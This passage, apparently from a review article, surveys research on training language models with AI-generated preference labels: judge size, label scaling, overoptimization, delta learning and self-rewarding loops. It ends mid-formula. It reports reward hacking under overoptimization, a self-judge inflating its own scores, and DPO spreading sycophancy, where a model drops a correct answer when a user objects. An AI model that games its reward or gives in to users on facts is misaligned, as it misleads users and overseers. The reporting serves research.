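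Lee and colleagues also tested whether higher agreement leads to a better policy. They trained one policy on labels from the base prompt and another on labels from the best prompt, and raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on the best prompt's labels matched held-out human choices less often, at 74.2%, than the one trained on the base prompt's labels, at 77.9%. For helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on AI labels, yet the two policies were about equally good. Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the answers.

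### Larger judges

Agreement with human labels rises with the size of the judge. On summarisation it was 62.7% for PaLM 2 Extra Small, 73.8% for Small and 78.0% for Large. Part of the reason may be that the order of the answers affects smaller models more. The smallest model chose the same position before and after a swap on 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for the middle one and 18% for the largest. Even so, a policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly worse than the 71% achieved with the largest model's labels.

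*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined judge size using newer models, all from the Qwen3 family. A generative reward model is an AI judge that writes its verdict as text. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge labelled fresh pairs of stories from a policy during DPO, and the evaluator compared the policies' stories. The researchers converted the evaluator's verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

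When judges gave a verdict immediately, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one. The policy trained with the largest judge therefore led the one trained with the smallest by 231 points, which corresponds to winning about 79% of the time. Enlarging the judge can help even when it is already bigger than the policy.

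Accuracy was a poor guide to which judges trained the best policies. At every size, judges trained to reason first agreed with the evaluator more often than judges trained to answer immediately. But their policies had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings, and averaged 126 points lower across all eight. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so this doesn't show that reasoning was the cause. Comparing versions of a single reasoning judge from different stages of its training avoids that problem, and a version with 79.2% accuracy still trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

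A model produced these ratings, and people might rate the stories differently. The evaluator also answers immediately and belongs to the same family as the judges, so it could favour the policies trained by immediate-answer judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose those policies' stories in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by the immediate-answer judge opened with the same line.

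### More pairs and fresher pairs

Cheap labels let developers label many more pairs, but the return on each extra pair falls quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Training on $M$ comparisons can reveal something about at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The resulting bound on the average gain is

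$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the developers allow. The minimum appears because the policy has to move to use the information in the labels. Extra labels don't help if $K$ is small, and the policy can move further than the labels justify if $K$ is much larger than $\log M$.

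To test the formula, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They then used each of these smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and one proportional to the number of pairs explained only 57.1%. When the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels, a curve of the $\sqrt{\log M}$ form still fitted well.

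Going from 600 pairs to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, the cost of 10,000 human labels would pay for about 110,000 AI labels, which would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 12%. So even a small loss of label quality could cancel the benefit of more labels. However, Aouad and colleagues selected answers with a reward model and did not train a policy, and their noise was random. Unlike random noise, a judge's bias would not average out as the number of pairs grew.

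Their largest dataset also had more prompts than the smallest, with 300 pairs for each. This fits the finding in *Tulu 3* that new prompts helped but more pairs from the same answers did not. In older experiments with GPT-3 models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the result depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answer and less on the rejected one.

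Some methods fall between using a fixed set of pairs and the online method of Guo and colleagues. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the freshness of answers as a matter of degree, set by how many training steps pass between updates to the model that writes them. It also notes that DPO in several rounds, with new answers for each, often does better than a single round on fixed pairs.

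How much on-policy pairs help may depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that they help mostly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. Sun and colleagues' results don't fit this neatly, since the source of the pairs made a large difference on their chat benchmark, in opposite directions for different models. Choosing carefully which on-policy pairs to label may not add much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection methods for online DPO with a fixed number of labels and found random selection hard to beat.

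### Training too far

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers to measure how much reward hacking lowers quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. When they optimised answers against the smaller models, the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One method they tested was best-of-$n$ sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and the other was reinforcement learning. The gains in gold score were

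$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the formula for best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. After fitting this formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

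Larger reward models and more data both improved gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, though this result may depend on the experiment's settings.

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the results with reference summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well.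 With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately. The preference labels in this dataset came from people, so the effect can occur without AI labels.

Training statistics didn't reveal the decline. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and how often the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. Developers therefore need a separate evaluation to decide when to stop training. They can also collect new labels as the policy changes, but each round of retraining a reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline by less than the last, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

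In the online experiments with Qwen3, a weaker penalty gave a higher peak rating, 1122 with $\beta = 0.002$ compared with 357 with $\beta = 0.1$. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier results, because training may have ended before any decline began. By a smoothed estimate, even the policy with the weakest penalty had moved less than 1 nat from its starting point when it reached its peak. Declines appeared in longer runs with judges that reasoned before judging. Under a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460.

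### From annotators to users

An AI judge's preferences may differ from those of users even when raters like a policy trained on its labels. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared language models' preferences with votes on 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because vote counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question. They then asked four language models to rank a sample of these answers.

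The models' rankings barely correlated with people's votes. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.00 for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. A simple predictor using scores for each answer's logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36, so the text did contain some information about how people had voted.

The researchers also had models write answers aimed at four levels of engagement. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations to attract more votes. Real answers with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with emotional appeal or memorable phrasing tended to get more. The predictions of a predictor trained on the AI-written answers had a correlation of −0.07 with the votes on real ones.

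This is good evidence that AI judges can't stand in for votes, but votes don't reflect preferences alone. They also depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it. When 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with matched real ones and said which they would rather like or endorse, they chose the AI-written answer 60.4% of the time, even though they usually recognised the real answer as the more human. This suggests that AI preferences match people's side-by-side choices better than their votes on a website. Zhang and colleagues did not study people using an assistant for their own purposes, and someone who needs help with a problem may well want a thorough explanation that would get few votes on a forum.

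## Whether the gains come from the labels, a stronger teacher or the contrast

A policy may improve after DPO on AI-labelled pairs for several reasons. The judge's verdicts may contain information the policy lacked. The judge may be a stronger model whose labels transfer some of its ability. Or the improvement may come from the contrast between the two answers, provided the chosen one is usually better, regardless of how the pair was labelled.

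These three explanations lead to different predictions. If the gains come from the labels, replacing the judge with a crude rule should make the policy worse. If they come from learning from a stronger model, imitating that model's own answers should work about as well as training on its labels, and pairs made without any strong model should help little. If they come from the contrast between the answers, pairs of weak answers should be enough, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers should do harm. More than one explanation can be true, and many experiments change the answers and the labels together.

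### Demonstrations against labels

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using GPT-4 to train another model. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset whose answers came from GPT-3.5. In one condition, GPT-4 answered every prompt, and they fine-tuned a model to imitate its answers. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired a GPT-3.5 answer with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 choose between them, and trained the model on those choices with DPO.

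Each model's win rate was how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older GPT-3 model. This measure favoured learning from the labels, because GPT-4 graded answers with the same prompt it had used for labelling. Learning from GPT-4's labels after imitating GPT-3.5 could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers matched or beat learning from its labels for every base model. When models first imitated GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-3.5's, its labels added little or nothing. Using Claude to write the answers and label the pairs gave similar results.

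Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback clearly beats imitation only when the base model is strong enough and the model giving the labels is more capable than the one that wrote the demonstrations. Popular open datasets of the time used demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and labels from GPT-4, so some of the apparent benefit of feedback came from making up for the weaker model's demonstrations.

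One piece of evidence for the first condition is a test that trained two models on each other's preference data as well as their own. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 68.5% on pairs containing Llama 7B's. Llama 7B's win rate was 45.0% on its own pairs and only 47.6% on Mistral's. The choice of base model mattered much more than whose answers the pairs contained.

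A simulation suggests why training on demonstrations can work better than preference training. It has 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers rank around the 80th percentile, and a student whose answers rank around the 40th. Even with perfect labels on 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, preference training produced a worse policy than imitating the teacher, because the pairs contained hardly any very good answers to reinforce.

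The researchers warned against extending their result to human feedback. People can often recognise a better answer than they would write, so their preferences can improve a model beyond the quality of their demonstrations. A language model can easily write a full answer, and labelling a pair may take more computation than writing one, because the model has to read both answers.

### Pairs made without a judge

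If the contrast between answers is enough, developers can arrange for one answer to be better and skip the judge. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLCD* with two prompts, one encouraging the model to follow a principle, such as being harmless, and the other encouraging it to break that principle. They automatically labelled the answer to the first prompt as preferred, trained a preference model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. On harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlining, the resulting policies beat ones trained with ordinary AI feedback.

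Labels based on which prompt produced each answer can be wrong, because a model may fail to follow the instruction or happen to write a good answer to the prompt meant to produce a bad one. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) therefore also has the model score both answers before training with DPO.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler rule, in which a larger model writes the chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family writes the rejected answer. They hypothesize that the gap in quality, or delta, can improve a policy even when neither answer is better than what the policy already writes.

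They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, starting from its supervised fine-tuned version. They kept the original prompts but replaced the strong models' answers and GPT-4o's labels, which they estimate cost about $10,000.

| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
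| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, relabelled by GPT-4o | 57.5 | 62.9 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The fifth row is the most direct test of the judge's verdicts, because the answers stay the same. GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of pairs, yet using its labels didn't raise the average, so knowing which model wrote an answer was as useful here as having a strong judge read it.

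It still mattered which answer was labelled as better. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2 instead, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

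The table doesn't completely rule out a stronger teacher as a source of the gains. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the starting policy on average, but it scored 63.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against the policy's 31.2. The policy gained an average of 8.1 points on the seven benchmarks where Qwen was ahead, compared with 2.6 on the other four. However, the original Tulu 3 pairs gave similar average gains, 7.5 and 2.8, so some benchmarks may be easier to improve on.

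Imitation explains the gains less well. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the policy. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than imitating a 72-billion-parameter model. However, the policy had already learned from strong models' answers and may have had little left to gain from more of them.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse, those that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's. In these pairings, both answers were much better than the policy's own, and training made both less probable, so the policy may have been learning to avoid good answers.

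Ai2 adopted the method for *Olmo 3* (2025). For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. A development version of the policy averaged 70.3 before this stage. Training it to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

This is the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues found, probably because the Olmo policy had already trained on a lot of high-quality reasoning. The Olmo team suggests that the chosen answers were weaker than that earlier data and no longer worth imitating. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the policy, so this isn't a test of weak answers alone. The gain remained after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In single runs, the policy reached 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it.

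### How two weak answers can show a direction

In a simple example from Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

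Imitation moves a policy towards an example, so it helps only if the example is better than what the policy already writes. DPO pushes the policy towards one answer and away from another, so whatever the two answers share largely cancels and the policy learns mostly from their differences. If the preferred answer has more headings, for example, the policy learns to add headings but not how many are enough.

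They also proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that answers yes or no. In their setting, each classifier is an arrow in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that arrow and the correct one. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70%, and 72° gives 60%.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate, and training pushes it towards the answers of a 70% accurate teacher and away from those of a 60% accurate one. Each teacher's arrow has a part in the correct direction, equal to the cosine of the arrow's angle from that direction, and a part that is error. The correct parts are 0.59 for the better teacher and 0.31 for the worse one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.28, so training pushes the student partly in the correct direction even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

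Some error remains too, and it does the most damage if it lines up with the student's own error. Training can improve the student when

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,q$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and $q$ measures how closely the remaining error aligns with the student's. In many dimensions, two unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $q$ is usually small. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

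However, the gain can be tiny. If the two teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, the best step takes the student from 80% to 80.2%, and a much larger step leaves it worse than when it started. If the teachers' errors point the same way, most of the error cancels, and the best step reaches about 87%. Pairing models from the same family may therefore help if they make similar mistakes. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be.

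### What else the contrast carries

The larger model's answers differ from the smaller one's in more than quality, and DPO can learn those differences too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, considered a feature, such as bold text, that appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's answers and $p_r$ of the smaller one's. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen answer with probability

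$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

In their experiments, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected mathematics answers perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. They then trained a small Olmo model on its original preference data, which contained answers from many models ranked by an AI judge, and its average score rose by 4.80 points. When they instead trained it on answers from a single pair of models, labelled by model size, its average score fell by a mean of 0.14 points across the pairs they tried.

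Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved on the single pairs for three of four policies. The gains remained well below those from the judge-ranked data, so the judge may have contributed something beyond variety. But the judge-ranked data also contained different answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of judge-ranked data when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on answers from one pair of Qwen models, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. The two groups used different policies and answer-writing models, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

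The contrast can also pass on an unintended trait. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without extended reasoning. About half of that model's preference pairs came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and for most of the rest GPT-4.1 picked the answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs with their labels swapped gave 0.6%.

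The training data contained no examples of a model giving in to objections, and the chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones. But Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained policies gave in. Training on the chosen answers by imitation produced less than half of the increase seen with DPO. Blank and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that the contrast itself teaches the policy, because swapping the labels reversed the effect. The GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the full increase, perhaps because their chosen answers came from many models.

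### Right and wrong answers in every combination

In mathematics, the obvious contrast is between a right answer and a wrong one. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much this contrast matters. They drew 16,500 problems from a public dataset in which each problem had at least one correct and one incorrect solution by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They trained Nemotron-8B, which was already good at mathematics.

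The first experiment used two preference datasets. One paired DeepSeek-R1 solutions, with a correct solution preferred over an incorrect one. The other paired unchecked solutions from two much weaker models, with s1-7B's preferred over s1-3B's. DPO improved the policy by similar amounts on both datasets, while imitation improved it only with the DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

The next experiment used 3,500 of the problems. Nemotron-4B wrote all the solutions, and the researchers paired them in every combination of right and wrong final answers. Before training, the policy averaged about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks. All four combinations raised the average, to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. The gain was largest when the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and smallest when both were wrong.

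On science and engineering questions outside the training data, the differences were smaller:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63% |

The two highest scores came from pairs in which the rejected answer was wrong. This would fit the idea that DPO works largely by pushing the policy away from rejected answers, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.63 points.

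Training the policy to prefer wrong answers to right ones still raised its mathematics score. Swapping the labels reverses the DPO gradient, so this should have made the policy worse if correctness were the main signal. The average of the results with original and swapped labels was at least 1.35 points above the starting score. Half the difference between the two results, a rough measure of what the direction of the label contributed, was at most 0.55 points.

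*Decomposing the Delta* attributes much of the remaining gain to the quality of the reasoning, but this experiment can't establish that by itself. Swapping the labels would normally reverse any difference in reasoning quality too, unless the wrong solutions were better reasoned than the right ones. The gain might instead come from something all four runs shared. For example, the researchers kept the best-performing version of the policy from shortly before training converged, which could have raised every score a little. Some models also improve when trained on random rewards, so a gain alone doesn't show that a policy learned from the labels.

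A separate experiment with solutions by s1-32B and s1-3B gives better evidence that reasoning matters. An AI judge rated each solution from 1 to 5 on its use of the facts given, its overall strategy, whether each step follows from the one before, accuracy of calculation, and lack of padding. The researchers then trained the policy on the pairs with the largest gap in one of these ratings. Training on 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics problems and 2.32 on harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder problems was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500.

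Step coherence was the most consistently useful rating for selecting pairs. But 87.1% of the 1,000 pairs selected for step coherence were also selected for overall strategy, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the two ratings. Selecting pairs also required a judge, although model size alone had been enough to decide which answer in each pair to prefer.

A stronger source of chosen solutions helped mainly outside mathematics. When s1-3B wrote all the rejected solutions, replacing s1-7B with more capable models to write the chosen ones barely changed the policy's mathematics scores but steadily improved its results in science and programming. As the chosen model improved, the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. The researchers suggest that the policy had little room left to improve in mathematics.

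These results weaken the case for correctness labels in a single round of DPO on a policy that already solves most of the problems. Checking the final answers there added at most about a point over the other combinations, and some of that difference could be due to chance. A weaker policy may learn more from correctness labels. Repeated rounds could also turn out differently, because a policy rewarded for wrong answers would generate the next set of pairs.

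## Models that judge their own answers

Some developers use no outside judge. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on pairs formed from those scores. The updated policy then writes and scores the next batch. The labels don't come from a stronger model, so any improvement has to come from what the policy can already do. The judge also changes each round, unlike in the experiment where Lee and colleagues used the starting model to judge a policy trained from it.

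### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that human preference data limits how good a policy can become, and that a frozen reward model can't improve as the policy does. They used Llama 2 70B both to answer prompts and to judge the answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. A model wrote the evaluations, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings, so the training started from human judgements.

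In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four answers to each. The policy then scored every answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and dropped prompts where the two scores were equal. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, using 3,964 pairs in the first self-judged round and 6,942 in the second.

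| | After fine-tuning | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, and later versions had a larger advantage over a fine-tuned baseline when the researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote them. But the answers became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which judged them for the win rate, may have favoured longer answers. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

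The judge improved too, but most of its skill came from the human rankings. Adding the evaluation examples before the loop began raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. The loop also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of the policy and decide when to stop each round.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues trained only on answers, and the model's judging improved as a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained both answering and judging. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing its own judgements two at a time and picking the one it considered more accurate. They used the resulting pairs of judgements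 for DPO, alongside the usual pairs of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, they chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers and rejected the longest of the low-scoring ones.

After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length control. On a benchmark of harder questions, the two methods scored 29.1% and 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, gave a worse result in the first round (24.6% against 27.9%), possibly because the reward model favoured long answers.

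Whether the judging itself improved is less clear. On 170 pairs of answers, the model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after four rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another test, each judge picked its best and worst answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. The judge trained on judgements agreed with GPT-4 64.5% of the time, and the ordinary self-rewarding judge 64.4%.

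The meta-judge also became biased towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training this rose to 98%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for answers from the starting model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, although their quality had not changed. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

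*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced scores with comparisons and used no human examples. Its policy, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of wins, adjusted for length. A verdict's reward is 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it disagrees. Reinforcement learning then trains answering and judging together.

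The length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% within a few dozen training steps, while answers stayed about the same length. Without the reward for the judge, it reached only 54.5%. Ou and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on the same model without their human-derived starting data. Self-rewarding scored 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model, and meta-rewarding scored 54.7%. This suggests the human examples mattered, although the newer model may also have had less room to improve.

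SERL's judge learns to be consistent, which doesn't necessarily make it accurate. The judge tends to lose reward for occasional mistakes because they conflict with the overall ranking, but it earns reward for a mistake it makes in nearly every comparison because that mistake determines the ranking.

### What a self-judge has to get right

The case for self-improvement depends on the premises that judging an answer is easier than producing it, that the model's mistakes in judging differ from its mistakes in answering, and that its judging improves along with its answers.

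Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judging can help. They had models answer questions and then judge their own answers, and compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of all the answers. The difference is the generation–verification gap. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers are right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, so that $f$ is its false-positive rate. Then

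$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}$$

If 40% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, the accepted answers are 64% accurate and the gap is 24 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever $t$ is larger than $f$, so judging doesn't have to be easier than answering. Suppose 90% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 80% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 87.5% of the time, which is less often than the answers are, but the accepted answers are 91.4% accurate.

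Checking a sudoku solution should be easier than finding one. Solving a puzzle can take a lot of searching, while checking it only requires going through a list of constraints, such as that no row repeats a digit. Song and colleagues tested this on four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were correct. For the smaller models in the family, the gap between these two figures was about zero. Even a simple check requires some skill, and Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains far less sudoku checking than mathematics checking.

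Judging its own answers helps a model little on trivia, because there are no steps to work through. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably write "Sydney" and then accept it when judging. On a set of real search questions, the same 72-billion-parameter model answered 41.5% correctly, and judging its own answers raised that by less than a percentage point. The result was similar for every model size tested.

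More recent work seems to contradict this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and only 12% of false ones. With those rates, the formula above would give an accuracy of 87%, up from 50%.

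The two results may conflict because the false answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues made theirs by altering the true score, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. A model can reject an arbitrary wrong score and still accept the wrong score it would have given itself. Song and colleagues' trivia test is closer to a self-rewarding loop, where all the mistakes are the policy's own, although the models they tested were older and had only been pretrained.

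A model sometimes answers better than it judges. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong.

A model's mistakes in judging can also depend on how the question is asked. When Song and colleagues had a small Qwen model label answers as correct or incorrect, the gap was 5.3 points, compared with 2.8 when it scored them from 1 to 10. Keeping only answers that passed both checks raised the gap to 7.7. Combining checks can therefore remove some mistakes, but not those the model makes in every format, including any preference for its own style that the checks share.

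The premise about keeping pace has the least support. With a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to spot. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Some of the early improvement in the smaller models came from learning the required answer format, not from solving more problems.

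The formula helps explain why progress stops. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and training eliminates every answer the judge rejects. In the first example, accuracy rises from 40% to 64% in one round and then stays there, because the judge accepts everything that remains. A judge that applied the rules of sudoku perfectly would leave only correct solutions, but for trivia, the remaining answers would include falsehoods the model had learned as facts.

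### Sharpening

A model that judges its own answers may just give higher scores to those it was already likely to write. Training then makes those answers even more likely without adding information about which ones are right. Huang and colleagues called this the sharpening mechanism. Song and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues used an answer's probability as its score and proved that training on the best-scoring answers is optimal under certain conditions.

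*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a similar loop, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy $\pi_t$. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current policy as the reference model, gives

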